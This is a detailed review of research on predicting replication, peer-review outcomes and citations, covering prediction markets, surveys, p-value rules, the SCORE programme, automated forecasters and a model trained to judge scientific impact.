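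The same finding can pass one criterion and fail another. The original studies had a median correlation of 0.25 and a median sample of 206, while the replications had medians of 0.10 and 545. Suppose one finding had these values. The replication's p-value would be about 0.02, so the finding would pass on significance and direction. The replication's confidence interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.18, which excludes the original 0.25, so the finding would fail the strictest criterion. The combined data would show a clearly significant correlation of about 0.14, so the finding would pass the most lenient criterion. A reader who had predicted a real but much smaller effect would have been right, but would get credit under only some of the criteria.

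Which papers counted as successes also depended on the criterion. Across pairs of criteria, the median correlation between verdicts was 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A forecasting contest therefore has to fix its criterion in advance. The researchers' own overall impressions had a correlation of 0.98 with significance and direction, the criterion that nearly all the contests described below chose.

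Even with a fixed criterion, success depends on how many people the replicators recruit, so forecasters need to know the planned sample size. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) estimate the chance that a finding with a p-value of exactly 0.05 would be significant again in a replication of the same size. The chance is 25% in experimental economics, 22% in psychology and 10% for social science experiments published in *Science* and *Nature*. Most replication projects use larger samples than the original studies, which raised expected success rates by about a third in the three projects Vu and Faridani examined.

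A failed replication can also be weaker evidence against the original claim than it seems. For an economics finding with a p-value of 0.05, Vu and Faridani put the chance that the true effect is close to zero at 16%. A successful replication of the same size lowers this to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%, because small studies often miss effects that exist. Failures in SCORE are stronger evidence because its replications had a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, though a lower chance of detecting a much smaller one. Forecasts are scored on the replication result, so someone who bets on success loses if the replication fails, even if the claim is true.

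### The early markets

Before SCORE, researchers had run markets and surveys alongside four large replication projects. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the results, which covered 103 findings, 7,850 trades and 7,380 survey answers. The participants, mainly academics, could read the original papers and the replication plans, including the chance of detecting the original effect. Everyone filled in the survey before trading, and the analysis left out people who never traded, so the markets and surveys had the same participants.

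Three of the projects used the 0.05 threshold. The fourth, Many Labs 2, had many laboratories test each finding and required a p-value below 0.0001, because such large combined samples can make even trivial effects significant at 0.05. In the table, a forecast counts as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. The fourth column shows the score for always predicting whichever outcome turned out to be more common.

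| Project | Findings | Replicated | Always betting on the commoner outcome | Markets correct | Surveys correct | Average market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 38% | 63% | 70% | 58% | 0.56 |
| Economics experiments | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% | 0.75 |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 54% | 75% | 67% | 0.64 |
| Experiments in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 62% | 86% | 86% | 0.63 |
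| All four | 103 | 49% | 51% | 73% | 66% | 0.63 |

The pooled figures are well above chance, but accuracy varied widely between projects. In economics, the traders did no better than someone who predicted success every time. On the *Science* and *Nature* experiments, they correctly predicted 18 of 21 outcomes. Those replications also used especially large samples, to allow for inflated original effects, so fewer of the failures are likely to have been due to chance.

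A prediction market's accuracy can change sharply even when its design stays the same. *Prediction Markets of Replicability*, a critical 2021 post on the Replication Index blog, separates the two rounds of trading in the psychology project. The first round had 47 traders and was right about 20 of 22 findings, which is close to perfect. The second had 45 traders and was right about 10 of 19, which is about what tossing a coin would achieve. Individual forecasters' scores on twenty or so findings are likely to be just as unstable.

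*Forecasting Replications with Prediction Markets and Surveys*, an earlier poster by Gordon, Viganola and Pfeiffer (2019), gives Brier scores for the pooled data. The markets scored 0.192 and the surveys 0.205, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Part of the error was due to optimism. Prices averaged 63% and survey answers 61%, but only 49% of the findings replicated. Subtracting 14 percentage points from every price would have improved the markets' Brier score by about 0.02 (the square of 0.14), without any better knowledge of the individual findings. Nobody could have known the exact correction in advance, but the average price was too high in all four projects.

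Optimism also helps to explain why traders were right more often when they expected a finding to fail than when they expected it to replicate. They were right about 28 of the 31 findings they expected to fail, but only 47 of the 72 they expected to replicate. Traders who generally trust published work will push a price below 50% only when they see something seriously wrong. Another reason, Gordon and colleagues suggest, is that the replications in the psychology and economics projects were too small to rule out false failures. Some of the findings that traders backed may therefore have been true even though they failed to replicate.

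The advantage of markets over surveys is less certain than the table suggests. Markets made 75 correct forecasts and surveys made 68, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gordon and colleagues found a clearer difference in the average distance between forecast and outcome, which was 0.384 for markets and 0.423 for surveys. But that measure favors exaggerated forecasts, and market prices were more extreme than average survey answers. On the Brier score, which does not favor exaggeration, markets led by only 0.013.

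Surveys could even beat the markets if their answers were averaged in a better way. In the poster, using only the quarter of participants whose answers varied most from one finding to the next gave the surveys 76% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.181, both better than the markets. This pattern was found in the same data used to measure the improvement, so the improvement is probably overstated. In the later paper, giving more weight to participants with varied answers helped less, and the surveys remained behind the markets on average distance.

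### SCORE's two human methods

SCORE tried to do the same thing on a much larger scale. According to Zimmer (2026) in *The New York Times*, DARPA's Adam Russell imagined something like a credit score for science, which officials could use to judge whether a finding was solid enough to support a policy. The Center for Open Science, an American nonprofit, coordinated both the selection of claims, from 3,900 papers in 62 journals, and the replications. Two independent teams collected human forecasts.

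Charles Twardy led Replication Markets, which used surveys and betting. Fiona Fidler of the University of Melbourne led repliCATS, which used structured group discussions. The published repliCATS dataset, *repliCATS-SCORE*, covers 4,000 claims and includes the participants' estimates from both rounds, their written reasons and the results of 38 methods of combining the estimates.

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compares forecasts by two teams, Replication Markets and repliCATS, for 3,000 papers. Both teams reached an AUC of 0.76, meaning they ranked a finding that replicated above one that didn't about three times in four. Replication Markets classified 73% of findings correctly and repliCATS 68%.

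These scores are based on only 37 replications, about 1% of the papers with forecasts. One team forecast 27 correctly (73%) and the other 25 (68%), a difference of two findings. If about half of the 37 replicated, chance in which findings were selected could move an AUC of 0.76 by roughly 0.16 in either direction. SCORE therefore provides good evidence that people can forecast replication better than chance, but almost no evidence about whether betting or discussion works better.

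News reports of SCORE gave higher figures. A Center for Open Science press release, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), reported success rates of 76% and 78% for the two methods "by best performing metric". Jones (2026) wrote in *Nature* that people scored 76–78% at their best. The figures of 73% and 68% are medians. Mody and colleagues also give ranges of 68% to 76% for Replication Markets and 59% to 78% for repliCATS, apparently across different ways of combining the same judgments. The press figures match the tops of those ranges, although the press release seems to have attached them to the wrong teams.

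The medians are a better guide to the methods' performance than the best scores. With 38 ways to combine the repliCATS judgments and 37 outcomes to check them against, the best method probably did well partly by luck. A user choosing a method before seeing the outcomes could have gotten any score in the range.

The number of replications also differs between accounts. Zimmer reports that experts were right about three-quarters of the time across 132 replications, but doesn't explain how this set relates to the 37. SCORE completed replications for 164 papers, and Mody and colleagues used only independent replications with high statistical power in their validation, so the 132 may include some that they left out. The AUC of 0.76 and the accuracies of 73% and 68% come from the 37. If the result for the 132 comes from comparable forecasts, it strengthens the general finding, since three-quarters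 is close to the results from the smaller set.

### Classic studies, new preprints and lay forecasters

Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, tested how well people could forecast replications of classic findings in social psychology and decision making. Half of the original papers had more than about 1,000 citations. Students at the University of Hong Kong carried out the replications as coursework or thesis projects, and researchers elsewhere received $50 each to bet on the results.

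Sixteen of the 28 findings (57%) replicated. The markets had predicted 70% and the survey 65%, so forecasters were again too optimistic. Each method was right about 18 findings, only two more than always predicting success would have been. The markets' Brier score was 0.22 and the survey's was 0.24. Giving every finding a 57% chance would have scored 0.245, so the survey was barely more accurate than a forecast based only on the overall success rate.

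The correlation between price and outcome was 0.43, lower than the 0.58 in the four earlier projects, but the sample is too small to show that classic studies are harder to forecast. The correlation was 0.08 for the 12 findings in the first round of trading and 0.56 for the 16 in the second. Eight of the 28 questions were more complicated than usual because a replication succeeded only if a stated number of separate results were significant. As in the earlier projects, the markets' lead over the survey looked larger when measured by average distance from the outcome than by Brier score. Chandrashekar and colleagues found no reliable difference in Brier score.

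Forecasters judging COVID-19 preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review, had little earlier work to go on, and the findings had no reputation yet. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) asked groups of beginners and groups of more experienced participants to judge whether 100 claims would replicate, using a structured discussion. Replicators then tested 29 of the claims with large samples.

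In an earlier version of the study, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023) concluded that judging the credibility of some research findings may not require expertise. This is a reasonable reading, but 29 outcomes are too few to reveal a modest advantage for either group, since the margin of error is about 17 percentage points if a group's accuracy is around 65%. The discussion could also have helped beginners more than experts, because a beginner who misses a flaw may hear about it from someone else. The result therefore applies to beginners working within a good procedure, who may perform better than they would alone.

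Laypeople can also beat chance. In a synopsis on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2019) report that they asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology whether 27 well-known social science findings would replicate, and that these people were right 58% of the time. The researchers wanted to know whether intuitive plausibility predicts replication, and it seems to, though weakly. The participants read short, plain descriptions of each study, so someone with expertise had already worked out what the study claimed.

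Academics surveyed in the psychology replication project also scored 58%. A score above 50% is therefore not necessarily evidence of professional judgment. Some findings fail to replicate because they were never plausible, and a sensible outsider can see this as easily as an academic. The two figures come from different findings, so they do not show that academics and the public are equally good at these predictions. To measure what training adds, researchers would need to give both groups the same findings and compare their scores.

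### Forecasting from the p-value alone

An even simpler method was nearly as accurate as the markets. In the pooled data from the four early projects, about 74% of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) turned this into a rule that predicts success if the p-value is below 0.005 and failure otherwise. The rule was right about 74 of the 103 findings (72%), and the markets were right about 75.

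The rule works because a study with a large true effect and a large sample will usually produce a very small p-value, and so will a repeat of that study. A p-value just under 0.05 more often reflects a small effect that looked larger by chance in that sample. Journals' preference for significant results affects how many such findings get published, but Vu and Faridani show that it does not change how likely a finding with a given p-value is to replicate. Other researchers had already proposed the 0.005 threshold as a stricter standard for statistical significance, so it was not chosen to fit these outcomes.

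Of the 53 findings that failed to replicate, the rule correctly predicted 39 and the markets 28. But the rule also predicted failure for 15 findings that did replicate, compared with 3 for the markets. A funder who wants to avoid building on weak findings might prefer the rule, and one who wants to avoid dismissing good work might prefer the markets.

Knowing a finding's field also helped a good deal in predicting whether it would replicate. According to Replication Index, 18 of the 54 social psychology findings replicated, compared with 32 of the other 49. Someone who bet against every social psychology finding and in favour of all the others, without reading any of the papers, would have been right 68 times, or 66%, the same as the surveys. This rule has the benefit of hindsight, although doubts about social psychology were already spreading when the first market opened in 2012.

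Vu and Faridani developed a more careful forecast from the same kind of information. They used the published test results in each field to estimate how large true effects usually are, allowing for journals' preference for significant findings. They then combined this estimate with each finding's p-value to calculate the probability that the planned replication would produce a significant result. A finding with a p-value of 0.04 receives a lower forecast in a field where most effects are tiny than in one where many are large. They fitted the model without using any replication outcomes, which the traders didn't have either.

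They compared this model with the markets on 70 findings from three of the four early projects, leaving out Many Labs 2. The model's Brier score was 0.216 and the markets' was 0.220, a difference far too small to show which was better. The model did better in economics, with 0.188 against 0.226, but the markets did better on the *Science* and *Nature* experiments, with 0.190 against 0.217. In psychology both scored 0.243, barely better than predicting 50% for every finding. The overall scores weight each field equally, so the small economics project had as much influence as the much larger psychology one.

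This is a serious problem for using these scores as evidence of research taste. Forecasters in the markets could draw on their knowledge of the methods, the theory, the authors and earlier replication attempts. But if a formula that uses only the p-value does equally well, a person could reach 72% by learning to find that number, so a good score alone can't show that a forecaster used any of that knowledge.

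Despite the equal scores, the traders knew something that the p-value did not contain. Gordon and colleagues compared statistical models of the outcomes using AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra complexity and on which lower is better. The p-value alone scored 131, the market price alone 114 and the two together 105. Adding the price improved on the p-value alone, but adding the p-value also improved on the price alone, so the traders had not made full use of the p-value.

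Replication Index, which is generally critical of the markets, reached the same conclusion with a different analysis. Among findings that the market rated similarly, the odds of replication were about four times as high if the original p-value was below 0.005. The social psychology findings show how much p-values could have helped the traders. The traders expected 27 of these findings to replicate, and 16 did. A measure based on p-values also predicted replication for 19 of those 27, of which 14 replicated. Of the other eight, two replicated.

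Traders missed other public information too. One finding tested in Many Labs 2 was that asking people about their marriage before their life satisfaction changes how the two answers are related. A 2005 review of earlier studies had shown that the original result was unusual and the true effect much smaller. Traders still put the finding's chance of replicating at 72%, and it failed to replicate. A forecaster with good taste would presumably have known about the review or looked for one.

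Twardy (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, concluded from these gaps that accuracy of 80–90% should be possible. Simple models based on p-values or on a paper's text did nearly as well as the early markets, but "with different predictions", so combining them ought to do better. The early traders had also had no chance to learn from their mistakes. Twardy thought that Replication Markets had probably fallen short of 80–90%. Its median five years later was 73%, the same as the early markets' accuracy, although the findings were different and more varied. That figure isn't due to the traders alone, because the project had set its opening prices according to p-values.

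## Machines predicting whether published findings replicate

Replication Markets spent roughly $660 per claim on human forecasts, so a program that only matched people's accuracy would still be useful. In 2019 and 2020, two research groups reported building such programs.

### The first models

Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, collected 131 replications from four projects in psychology and economics, of which 56 had succeeded. They described each study by its statistics, such as sample size, effect size and p-value, and by less obvious details, including the paper's length, its citations and the authors' seniority. They had no theory about which features mattered and left that to the algorithm. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, performed best. One tree might split the studies first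 by sample size and then by whether the finding is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on another.

They trained the model on four-fifths of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with many different splits. The model was typically right about 70% of the time, with an AUC of 0.79. Always predicting failure would have been right 57% of the time. The three most useful features were the p-value, the effect size and the original study's statistical power, which contain largely the same information. Interaction effects replicated less often than other findings (8 of 41, compared with 48 of 90).

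Altmejd and colleagues had used the same tests to choose an algorithm and to report its accuracy, so some of the 70% could have been luck. They therefore registered forecasts for 21 experiments from *Science* and *Nature* before anyone had replicated them. The model was right about 15 (71%), close to the accuracy of the p-value rule in the early projects and only two more than it would have got right by always predicting success. It was trained on a set in which 43% of findings replicated, but 62% of the new ones did. Where it disagreed with human forecasters, it had often wrongly predicted failure.

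No model could predict every replication correctly, because the results depend partly on chance. If every finding is true and each replication has a 90% chance of detecting it, a forecaster who knows this will still be wrong about 10% of the time.

In *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence*, Yang, Youyou and Uzzi (2020) predicted replication from a paper's words instead of its statistics. According to *The Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Machine Intelligence*, a 2019 conference abstract of the work, they trained a model on 96 replicated studies and tested it on 317 others from various disciplines. Its best AUC was 0.78, and they judged it as accurate as prediction markets. Uzzi says in Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the "Replication Crisis"* that a paper's numbers "were basically uncorrelated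 with replication". This is hard to reconcile with Altmejd and colleagues' results, or with the success of the p-value rule.

It is also unclear what such a model learns from the text. In 2023 the same group trained a text model on 388 replicated studies and used it to estimate the replicability of more than 14,000 psychology papers. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found 37 duplicate entries in the training data, so the same paper could have appeared in both training and testing. After they removed the duplicates and retuned the model, its accuracy was 70%, compared with 68% originally, so the duplicates did not explain its accuracy.

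More troublingly, they also found that the model's scores were correlated with features of the writing that have no obvious bearing on replication, such as the number of nouns in a paper. Writing style differs between journals and branches of psychology, and so do replication rates. A model could therefore do fairly well by recognising the prose of social psychology, much as a person could by betting against every social psychology finding.

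### SCORE's three systems

SCORE paid three teams to build automated forecasters. Sarah Rajtmajer's team at Pennsylvania State University created Synthetic Markets, in which simple programs, or bots, trade shares. *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (Rajtmajer, Griffin and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype that extracts 41 features from each paper, including p-values, citation counts and funding acknowledgements. Each bot buys only one kind of share, "will replicate" or "will not replicate", and only when a paper's features fall within the region the bot covers. A logarithmic market scoring rule sets the price. During training, the program deletes bots that lose money and copies the profitable ones with small random changes.

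The prototype was right about 89% of the papers it scored, but it scored only 68 of 192. No bot traded on the other 124 because none had been trained on a similar enough paper. Guessing those by coin toss would have brought overall accuracy to about 64%. Leaving papers unscored is reasonable when a funder only wants to pick out some findings that are likely to replicate, but it means the 89% can't be compared with the accuracy of people who had to judge every claim.

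MACROSCORE, from Jay Pujara's team at the University of Southern California, is built around a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. *Assessing scientific research papers with knowledge graphs* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) describes the details the system takes from articles, such as sample and effect sizes. MACRO-SCORE's project page, *Scoring Scientific Research*, adds networks of citations and co-authors. A finding's score can therefore depend on who wrote the paper and what it cites, as well as on its statistics.

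The third system, A+, came from the company Two Six Technologies. *Toward A Robust Method for Understanding the Replicability of Research* (Gelman, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes early work by its team. They turned each PDF into an "argument structure" that links the paper's claims to its studies, samples and statistical tests, and measured how readable, subjective and positive the writing was. Their classifier was right about 10 of 11 test papers, but seven of the 11 had failed to replicate, so always predicting failure would have been right about seven. The classifier used only the p-value and whether the paper reported an effect size, so its success is not evidence that the argument structures help.

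These early results did not carry over to SCORE's own claims. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the three systems failed to distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not. They had designed the systems to predict human experts' judgments of replicability, and the systems matched the distribution of those judgments modestly well.

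A program can match the distribution of human forecasts without containing any information about which papers will replicate. Shuffling the human forecasts at random among the papers, for example, would match the distribution perfectly. Even a program that predicts individual human forecasts fairly well can lose most of what the humans know. SCORE's human forecasts had an AUC of 0.76, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.45 with the outcomes. If a program's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the human forecasts and contain no other information about the outcomes, their correlation with the outcomes will be about 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.23, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.63. A sample of 37 replications, the number behind the human AUC, is too small to reliably distinguish that from guessing.

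Replication is a proxy for whether a claim is true, and a human forecast is a proxy for replication. A program trained on the forecasts also learns people's mistakes, including their optimism. It could learn easily detected habits, such as trusting well-known journals, but miss the careful reading that made some forecasts accurate. It might then resemble the experts without matching their skill. SCORE had good reason to accept this risk because it had human judgments on thousands of claims but replication results for very few.

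Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Zimmer that AI was "picking up some kind of signal" but would have to become much more accurate before anyone could rely on it alone. Programs that learned from real replication results did no better at first, so training on human judgments probably doesn't fully explain the failure.

### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

Those programs were entries in a public competition that the Center for Open Science launched in 2025. Teams could use any automated method, including large language models and agents. The Center supplied an initial 300 replication outcomes for training. For each new claim, teams received its wording, details of the article and, where available, the original statistics. They then submitted a probability that the claim would replicate. Each team could enter up to three sets of forecasts per round, and only its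 best set counted towards the prizes.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries due | October 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Source of claims | SCORE | SCORE | Health behaviour studies |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate, top-rated fifth | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
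| Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth | – | 33% | 29% |

The Center for Open Science (2025) reported in *Predicting Replicability Challenge* that every team in round one did worse than if it had answered 50% for every claim. All the teams did better than random numbers between 0 and 1, but those would score about 0.33 on average, where lower is better. The preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, which covers the first two rounds, gives a median AUC of 0.53 and a median accuracy of 51%. Since 52% of the claims replicated, always answering "yes" would have been slightly more accurate than the median.

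The organisers then released the round-one outcomes for training, and results improved in round two. Every team's best entry scored below 0.25, the median AUC rose to 0.66, and the median accuracy rose to 63%. A score just below 0.25 is weak evidence of skill, because always answering 55% would have scored 0.2475. The gap between 78% and 33% is better evidence that the models could tell strong claims from weak ones. Part of the improvement may have come from a closer match between training and test data, since both the released outcomes and the new claims came from SCORE.

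That match was absent in round three, whose claims came from the Replicability Project: Health Behavior. The models still separated the claims fairly well, as 61% of those ranked in the top fifth replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom fifth. But only 8 of the 15 teams scored below 0.25. The Center for Open Science attributes the decline partly to slightly weaker discrimination, but suspects that worse calibration mattered more. Just over half of the claims in earlier rounds had replicated, and teams may have expected the same again, but only 46% did.

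The lower base rate can explain only a small part of the decline. If a model's forecasts averaged 55% when 46% of claims replicated, lowering them all by nine points would have improved its Brier score by 0.09², or about 0.008, but several teams scored well above 0.25. Calibration was worst among the most confident predictions of success, where far fewer claims replicated than the models had forecast. The Brier score penalizes such errors heavily because it squares them. A model can therefore keep some ability to rank claims in a new field even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

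The small sample makes any explanation tentative. The fall in the replication rate from 55% to 46% amounts to three or four findings out of 41. The top fifth contains about eight claims, and models that use similar information will tend to put the same claims there, so one or two surprising replications could change the 61% noticeably.

After round two, the Center for Open Science said that automated prediction would be a viable way to evaluate research only if models consistently scored below 0.20. If half of the findings replicate, a well-calibrated forecaster who always answers 72% or 28% is right 72% of the time and scores about 0.20. The early human markets scored narrowly below the threshold, but the surveys run alongside them and the later markets on classic findings did not. The threshold is therefore close to the best that groups of people have managed.

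The organisers' reports on the three rounds do not explain how the winning teams made their forecasts. The rules require every team to publish a description of its methods, and the Center for Open Science planned a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, including a comparison with SCORE's automated systems. That analysis could show whether the improvement in round two came from better methods or mainly from better training data, and whether the strongest models did more than combine p-values with the base rates of different fields.

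### Markets with people and bots

Twardy had suggested that people and simple models might do better together because they make different predictions. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea by letting researchers trade against bots like those in Synthetic Markets. The study came out in May 2026, but the markets ran in April 2023, before SCORE's replication results were public.

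The team trained the bots on 402 replication outcomes and held back 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields. The 97 researchers who took part had the papers two days in advance, then traded online for 12 hours with $25 per claim. The bots had $500 each so that they would not run out of money. For every claim, the team ran a market with bots alone and a hybrid market with bots and people. For the 15 claims in economics, sociology and psychology, it also ran a market with people alone.

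In the study by Chakravorti and colleagues, the hybrid market did worse than people alone in psychology, where the average distance between price and outcome was 0.523 for the hybrid and 0.378 for people. It also did worse than the bots alone in marketing and education. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that hybrid markets consistently matched or beat both alternatives. An AI-assisted critique on PREreview, a platform for reviews of preprints, also faults the study for giving no margins of error for comparisons based on five claims each.

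The critique also points out that the bots predicted success for all 30 claims, at prices between 0.61 and 0.76. Seventeen of the claims replicated, so the bots were right 17 times, as often as a rule that always predicts success. The hybrid markets were right 16 times. The published prices give Brier scores of 0.249 for the bots and 0.246 for the hybrids. Forecasting the 57% base rate for every claim would also have scored 0.246.

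The prices were slightly informative about which claims would replicate. The AUC was 0.62 for the bots and 0.65 for the hybrids, but with 30 claims, chance alone could move either figure by about 0.2.

On the 15 claims that all three kinds of market covered, the Brier scores were 0.262 for bots, 0.258 for hybrids and 0.244 for people. One sociology claim has a price of 0.23 in the human market but appears in the results as a prediction of success, so one of the two entries must be wrong. If the price is wrong, the human score is slightly too high.

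Individual prices suggest how the bots could have made the hybrid markets less accurate. People trading alone priced one psychology finding at 0.17, bots alone priced it at 0.71, and the hybrid market ended at 0.57. The finding failed to replicate. Two economics findings that also failed were priced at 0.43 in the human markets and above 0.5 in the hybrid markets. When well-funded bots always bet on replication, human traders have to spend money countering those bets before the price can reflect any doubts. A fairer test of Twardy's idea would use a model that can predict failure, and would weight its forecasts by its past accuracy instead of its budget.

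### Comparing people and machines

The 21 experiments from *Science* and *Nature* allow the cleanest comparison, because the random forest and the human forecasters predicted the same findings before the results were known. The market was right about 18 and the model about 15. The average distance between forecast and outcome, a measure that favours bold forecasts, was 0.30 for the market, 0.35 for the survey and 0.43 for the model. Altmejd and colleagues found the difference between the model and the market statistically significant but called for more data.

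Comparisons within SCORE are less secure. The median AUC of 0.66 from the Challenge's second round is hard to compare with the 0.76 of SCORE's human forecasters, because the human figure is very imprecise and the models were tested on a different set of claims. The preprint on the first two rounds describes the top models as "in line with or ahead of prior efforts", depending on which claims are compared. Those models could train on 132 SCORE outcomes that SCORE's human forecasters never saw. Traders in the early markets had a different advantage, because they could read the replication plans.

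The machines in these comparisons also differ in age. The random forest dates from 2019, the published prototypes of Synthetic Markets and A+ from 2021 and 2022, and the hybrid markets' bots from 2023. Their results are weak evidence of what current language models can do. The Challenge was open to such models, and its third round, in spring 2026, is the most recent test of automated forecasting on an unfamiliar set of claims, but it had no human forecasters for comparison.

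## Predicting peer review, publication and citations

Besides replication, forecasters can predict how other researchers will receive a paper or proposal: whether a conference will accept it, which journal will publish it, or how often later papers will cite it.

A few reviewers and editors decide within months whether a paper deserves publication, and the outcome depends heavily on who reviews it. Citations depend less on any one person's judgment, because far more researchers decide separately, over years, whether to use or mention the work. But citations are not independent of the publication decision, because the journal's name also influences who cites a paper.

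### How often two committees agree

Peer review decisions are hard to predict when they depend on who the reviewers are. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how much its decisions do. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 170 of 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, an experiment described in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report a larger version from 2021 in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They copied a random tenth of the submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and chairs, who did not know about the other copy.

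The two committees made different decisions on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%). Each accepted about 22.7% of the papers, and committees accepting papers at random at that rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. About half of the papers that one committee accepted (50.6%) were rejected by the other. Rejections were more consistent, since each committee accepted only 14.9% of the papers that the other rejected. The 2014 committees had disagreed on 25.9% of their papers, so the conference's growth had not made its decisions noticeably less consistent.

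Authors withdrew 118 of the papers after seeing their first reviews, and the 23.0% figure counts these as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on about 27% of the remaining papers. But chairs had marked some decisions as ones that could go either way, and allowing for these lowers the 23.0% figure to 16.0%.

A second committee can be treated as a very well-informed forecaster of the first committee's decision, since it has read the whole paper, including the results, and applies the same criteria. Its decision matches the first committee's 77.0% of the time, while predicting rejection for every paper would be right 77.3% of the time. Its decisions are still informative, because the first committee accepts 49% of the papers that the second accepts and 15% of those it rejects. Using these two rates as forecasts would give a Brier score of 0.155, compared with 0.175 for always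 forecasting the base rate, and an AUC of 0.67.

A forecaster could do better than this by predicting what committees think on average, instead of copying one committee's errors. The committees' average final scores had a correlation of 0.59. If their errors are independent, even a forecaster who knew the average verdict of a thousand committees could reach a correlation of only about 0.77 (the square root of 0.59) with any one committee's scores.

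The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists, where chance would have produced about one. Their choices were therefore a poor standard for testing whether someone can spot exceptional work, which is what people most want good taste to find.

### Authors predicting the reviewers

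Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021 for the probability that each of their papers would be accepted. They received 9,907 answers about 6,278 papers. Although the question mentioned that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years, the median answer was 70%. The conference accepted 25.8%.

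The authors' Brier scores averaged 0.40 for men and 0.44 for women, while forecasting the base rate of 25% every time would have scored about 0.19. Optimism accounts for much of the gap. The average forecast was about 41 points too high, and subtracting that from every answer would improve the men's score by about 0.17, to roughly 0.23, which is still worse than 0.19. Forecasts up to 35% matched the actual acceptance rates well. Above 35%, acceptance rates did not rise with the forecast, so papers given a 90% chance were accepted about as often as those given 50%.

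Authors were better at comparing their own papers. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted one higher for scientific contribution about two-thirds of the time. General optimism doesn't bias such a ranking, because an author who overrates everything overrates both papers. Co-authors who ranked the same papers also disagreed with each other about a third of the time, which makes it hard to blame bad reviewing alone for the authors' disagreement with the committees.

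Authors also distinguish a paper's quality from its chance of acceptance. In 7% of comparisons, they thought the paper that contributed less was more likely to be accepted. Someone who knows what reviewers like can therefore predict acceptance well without sharing their opinion of the work.

### Training a model on citations

The team behind *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* defines taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with potential for long-term impact, and measures impact by expected citations:

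I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here cₜ(p) is the number of new citations that paper p receives in year t after publication, and E is the expected value. A model has good judgment if it usually picks the paper with the larger I from two papers in the same field and period. Nobody can observe an infinite sum of expectations, so the team compares the citations that papers have received so far.

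The team built 720,341 training pairs from 2.1 million papers published through 2024, and 83% of the pairs were in physics. Both papers in a pair came from the same narrow subject and were published at about the same time, so a model could not succeed by favouring older papers or busier fields. The more-cited paper had to lead by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total.

The resulting model, Scientific Judge, reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, reasons in writing, and names the paper it predicts will have more citations. In training it makes eight attempts at each pair. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and the training program then makes the attempts that score above the average of the eight more likely. A pair on which all eight attempts succeed, or all fail, provides no training signal. Because the reward depends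 only on the final choice, training can reinforce any reasoning that tends to lead to the more-cited paper.

The main test used 1,000 new pairs with wider gaps, in which the leading paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. As in Trehan and Chopra's test, an answer counted only if it was right with the two papers shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the score of a model with 30 billion parameters from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4, a much more capable general model from OpenAI, scored 81.6% without this training.

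The trained model's lead of 1.1 points is only 11 pairs, which could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science (87.5% against 83.5%) and behind in physics (77.4% against 81.2%), where most of the training pairs came from. The result is better evidence that training can bring a small model up to the level of a large one than that it can take a model beyond that level. Some of the improvement in the smallest models came simply from answering more consistently. One scored 5.3% before training, far below what guessing would achieve, presumably because it tended to pick the same position whichever paper was there.

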